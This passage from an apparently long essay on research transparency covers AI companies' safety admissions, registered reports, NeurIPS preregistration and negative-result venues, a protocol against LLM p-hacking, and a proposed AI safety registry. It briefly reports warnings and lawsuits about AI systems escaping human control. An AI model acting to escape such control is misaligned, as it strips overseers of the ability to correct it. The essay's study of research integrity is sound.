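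An admission that helps a company is not necessarily insincere, since an honest company also benefits from a signal that is hard to fake. The critics are right that Anthropic benefits from its reputation for safety, but they also need to show that a careless company could have earned the same reputation just as easily. Publishing general warnings about AI would have done such a company little harm, but disclosing that a safeguard had failed unnoticed for eleven months might have harmed it considerably more.

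### What admissions have cost

Defenders of the companies reply that admissions do legal, political and commercial damage, which nobody would accept merely for publicity. There is good evidence of political damage. The first sentence of the statement against Anthropic cites the company's warning that self-improving AI could escape human control and accuses it of building such AI anyway. Without that warning, critics would have had to argue that the danger was real before they could accuse Anthropic of recklessness. OpenAI's pause likewise gave a competitor the chance to claim to have better safeguards.

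A commercial cost is harder to find. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement appeared, in the largest initial public offering on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Years of public warnings did not prevent the company from raising a record sum. The warnings might still have reduced what investors paid, or increased it by making the technology sound valuable, but there is no otherwise identical company without such warnings to compare.

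Legal costs may push companies toward or away from disclosing their failures. In October 2026, US states sued OpenAI over its claims about safety. A company that fears such lawsuits has reason to make fewer reassuring claims, and it may disclose a known fault to avoid being accused of hiding it. This pressure makes admissions more common but less informative about how careful a company is, because careless companies have the same reason to make them.

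Other lawsuits could have the opposite effect. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe new cases in November against AI companies over loss of control of their systems. In a case about harm, a published admission can help plaintiffs prove that the company knew about a danger. Its lawyers may then advise it to publish less, or to investigate less so that it has nothing to publish. Companies that continue to report serious failures despite that threat would give a stronger signal than any of the three gave in 2026.

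The lawsuits over OpenAI's claims could also reveal any failures that the company never reported. In US civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If these cases reach that stage, the states could learn which failures OpenAI knew about when it described its models as safe.

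## Trials of preregistration and of venues for negative results

A lawsuit can reveal a hidden failure only long after it happened. Journals and conferences have tried to prevent results from going unreported. Some decide whether to publish a study before its results are known, and others reserve space for negative results.

### Registered reports in psychology

The clearest evidence comes from psychology, where some journals offer registered reports. Authors submit their hypothesis and methods, and reviewers judge the plan. If the journal accepts it, the authors run the study and submit the results for a second review. As Chambers and Tzavella explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (2022), this review checks whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the evidence justifies their conclusions. Editors can't reject the paper because of its results.

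*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The result for the first hypothesis was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Publication bias alone would have to be extreme to produce this gap. Suppose 44% of completed studies had positive results. If positive results were published three times as often as others, as Franco and colleagues found in the social sciences, about 70% of ordinary papers would be positive. To reach 96%, positive results would have to be published about thirty times as often. Some of the gap probably comes from researchers adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, which a registered plan also discourages. Scheel and colleagues name both causes as a plausible explanation.

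The two groups may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis, since nobody assigned studies to the formats at random. A guarantee of publication is more useful to a researcher who has a risky idea, or who wants to recheck a doubtful finding, than to one who expects a positive result. Registered reports would then contain more false hypotheses, and fewer positive results, even if the ordinary papers were unbiased. For the doctoral thesis *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) set out to build a database of registered reports and closely matched ordinary papers. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it is hard to match papers on how confident their authors were beforehand.

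### Preregistration workshops at NeurIPS

After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, researchers brought the format to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in 2020 and 2021. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues said in their announcement, *The pre-registration workshop*, that authors would need to make their case from theory or published evidence, since they would have no results to show. Reviewers chose among the authors' proposals, and the authors then had about six months to run the experiments. According to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the second review would check only that they had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan.

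The first NeurIPS workshop led to 23 papers with results, which appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020). The second accepted ten proposals. Acceptance nearly guaranteed publication, but the bibliography dblp, in *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021), lists only three papers with results. Readers can tell that seven are missing from the proceedings because the accepted proposals are public. The seven teams may have published elsewhere, lost interest or found that their ideas failed.

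Nobody seems to have published the share of hypotheses that the experiments confirmed. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021) mentions a summary of positive and negative results from earlier years but gives no figures. Even a full count of the 23 papers would give an imprecise rate. If 44% were positive, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, which is still narrow enough to rule out a rate like the 96% in ordinary psychology papers.

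The number of proposals submitted is also hard to establish. *Reproducibility*, the 2025 paper on AI governance, says the workshops drew few submissions compared with the main conferences. The 2021 workshop appears to have been the last, and the organisers seem to have given no public reason for stopping. They had reported several requests to repeat the first workshop. The fall from 23 finished papers to three may have discouraged the organisers, but this is a guess.

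### When researchers can run the experiment first

Preregistration works only if researchers don't already know the result when they register. In machine learning they can often run an experiment privately, see it succeed and then register the result as a prediction. Registered reports have the same weakness, but a psychologist who secretly finished a study before submitting its plan would have to recruit and pay participants without knowing whether the journal would accept the plan.

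In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) use an imaginary study by the ancient Greek physician Hippocrates to show how a researcher can register a hypothesis after seeing the data. Hippocrates examines ten soldiers with brain injuries, notices which of his two hypotheses fits them and registers only that one. Requiring registration before data collection would prevent this. But most studies in language processing reuse existing datasets, so the rule would allow only one registered study per dataset.

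Søgaard and colleagues also object that researchers might register only hypotheses they expect to confirm, or register an idea to claim it and then never do the work. They would require preregistration only where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medical or legal applications, and perhaps for training very large language models. Large training runs also suit preregistration because few teams could afford to do one secretly before registering it.

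In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) describes preregistration in a fast-moving AI project. An AI agent working under Lu's direction tested whether ideas from physics could make language models smaller. Lu stored the predictions in a public repository that records when each file changed. An idea passed only if its effect exceeded the noise by three standard deviations, normally across at least three seeds. Lu expected most of the five main ideas to pass but abandoned all five, one because other researchers had already published an equivalent method. Lu also reports that 17 of the project's 18 completed studies were negative.

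The first two experiments took about a quarter of an hour, and the files containing their predictions have the same date. Someone could easily have run experiments this short before registering them. The failed predictions suggest that Lu did not, because a researcher who had already seen the results would have predicted them correctly. A successful prediction would not be evidence of this. But the failures did Lu little harm, because the paper presents the method of testing as its main contribution. A less careful researcher could register many unlikely ideas and look rigorous when they all failed.

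Preregistration also did not protect the project from bugs. One registered check passed with a correlation of 0.52, which fell to 0.05 when Lu excluded the filler tokens that filled most positions in the data. Lu had written a program to block the publication of unregistered results, but found no evidence that anyone had connected it. When Lu tested the part that detects numerical claims, it found none in the paper's manuscript and misread the "K" in "50K tokens" as a unit of temperature.

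Jake Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, propose a simpler preregistration template for research on prediction. According to Lu, researchers using it fix the question, data, metrics and baselines before they touch the test set. Unequal tuning would be easier to spot if the registered plan also stated how many trials each method would get. A researcher who dislikes the result can still abandon the paper, and Lu notes that Hofman and colleagues recommend registered reports to address this.

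### Registering before the model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes a protocol that makes it much harder to run an experiment before registering it. The protocol is for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort thousands of texts into categories. In such studies, a researcher can reword the prompt or change the model's settings until the totals support the desired conclusion. Under the protocol, the researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after registration.

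The researchers tested the protocol on two tasks in which the effect did not exist. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. The correct share was presumably zero, and they counted 3% or more as a false finding. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and 53% or more counted as a false finding. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and checked whether each false finding reappeared when they used the same combination on the next model.

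| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings among all usable results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False findings that reappeared on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

The protocol would therefore have blocked 74% of the false findings about reviews and 73% of those about diaries. The first row of the table, counted from the paper's full results, shows that on the diaries, a combination that had produced a false finding was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model. So searching for a favourable prompt had gained the researcher almost nothing, which is the protocol's aim. But many of these false findings were probably luck, since someone guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. On the reviews, a combination that had produced a false finding was more than twice as likely as average to produce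 another on the next model, so some of the bias carried over.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven combinations of task, prompt and settings that had produced false findings on the previous model, only one did so again on Grok 4.20. Four other combinations produced false findings on Grok 4.20 but had not on the previous model. A researcher who had waited for the new model and then searched for a favourable prompt could therefore have found one, so the protection came from registering the experiment in advance, not from using a newer model.

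The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false findings when the researcher registered the combination with the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that had worked most often on the models released so far. It blocked at least half when all the models came from one company, though these samples were small. In simulations with real effects added to the diary data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was ten days.

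A determined researcher could still cheat by registering several versions and reporting only the one that worked. If each of four independent versions had a 27% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. Thomas and colleagues point out that one register, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicates, and that another, OSF, eventually makes registrations public. Someone with early access to an unreleased model could also test prompts on it before registering. Vague eligibility rules would let a researcher exclude a model that produced an unwelcome result.

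The protocol does not directly test whether a training method works. A similar safeguard for the invented optimizer would be to fix both optimizers' settings now and compare the optimizers on the next suitable benchmark that someone else releases.

### Workshops and a conference category for negative results

Venues for negative results let researchers publish failures, but usually leave them free to choose which ones to submit. The *I Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop* (2020), first held at NeurIPS that December, invited unexpected or negative results, mainly in probabilistic machine learning. There seem to be no published figures on how many papers such workshops attract or how often those papers are cited, so it is unclear whether the workshops have changed what researchers publish. Karl and colleagues call them a great first step, but note that a 2011 special issue on unexpected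 results in *SIGKDD Explorations* had no successor.

For its 2026 main programme, NeurIPS asked authors to choose a contribution type, and one option was a paper whose main contribution is "in understanding a negative result" (NeurIPS, 2026). This wording should discourage papers on trivial failures, because reporting that a method didn't work isn't enough. It may also exclude sound and useful failures that nobody can yet explain. Unlike reviewers of registered reports, NeurIPS reviewers see the results before they decide. The conference opens on 6 December 2026, and NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many papers of this type it accepted.

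### The proposed track for refutations

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a place to challenge other people's published results. They point out that the largest conferences have no editors who can correct or withdraw a flawed paper after publication. Critics therefore turn to social media or stay silent. In one of their examples, a researcher found that the inventors of a new optimizer had tuned their baseline badly, but he described the problem only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it.

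Formal critiques can also go largely unnoticed. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one in the online journal *Distill* that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. A single pair is weak evidence about critiques in general, and the original was so well known that few papers could match its citations. They also describe Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. Its paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible.

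NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal as a position paper in 2025 but does not appear to have created the proposed track. For 2026 it instead made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which had run separately for years, an official track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a paper first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The track is open to confirmations, partial replications and failed reproductions of papers from 2025 or later.

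This meets only part of the demand. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided the name "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading story. For example, several studies concluded that AI models would rapidly deteriorate as they learned from text written by earlier models. In those experiments, each new model learned only from its predecessor's output. When other researchers mixed in real data, the models deteriorated little or not at all. The new track covers whether published claims generalise, so it might accept a critique like this, but not one of a paper from 2024.

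The reproducibility track has one advantage over a track for refutations alone, which would create its own publication bias. Suppose ten teams independently check a sound paper, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a fault. The chance that at least one team does so is 40%, and if only refutations are publishable, readers will not see the other teams' results. Critics could also pick easy targets or pursue grudges. Schaeffer and colleagues want the criticised authors to take part in the review, which should catch some unfair attacks but could also let those authors obstruct fair ones.

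### A registry and a journal for AI safety

AI safety has no register of experiments. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes a possible one, linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. If most researchers used it, others could count the registered experiments whose results were never reported.

The post ends by rejecting its own proposal as too costly and unlikely to succeed. Experienced researchers would have to spend time screening out incompetent work. Private research would stay outside the register, so a company could choose which experiments to enter. If a registered study never appeared, people might infer that it had found something dangerous. The exception needed for dangerous findings would also give researchers an excuse to hide embarrassing results. The post suggests cheaper steps, such as small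 grants for writing up negative results.

A journal for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was being set up in early 2026. Its founders announced that they had an advisory board and a year's funding, and hoped to take submissions from April at the earliest. They plan to pay reviewers and to publish with each paper a guide, written by the reviewers, to its main contribution and caveats. The guides could help readers judge how much a negative result proves.

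However, the journal will do little to get unreported negative results published, because it will concentrate on theory at first and has no plans to publish replications of experiments. When a reader asked whether it would accept studies based on their design, before the results were known, one of the founders replied that this was probably a low priority because he expected publication bias to affect theoretical work less.
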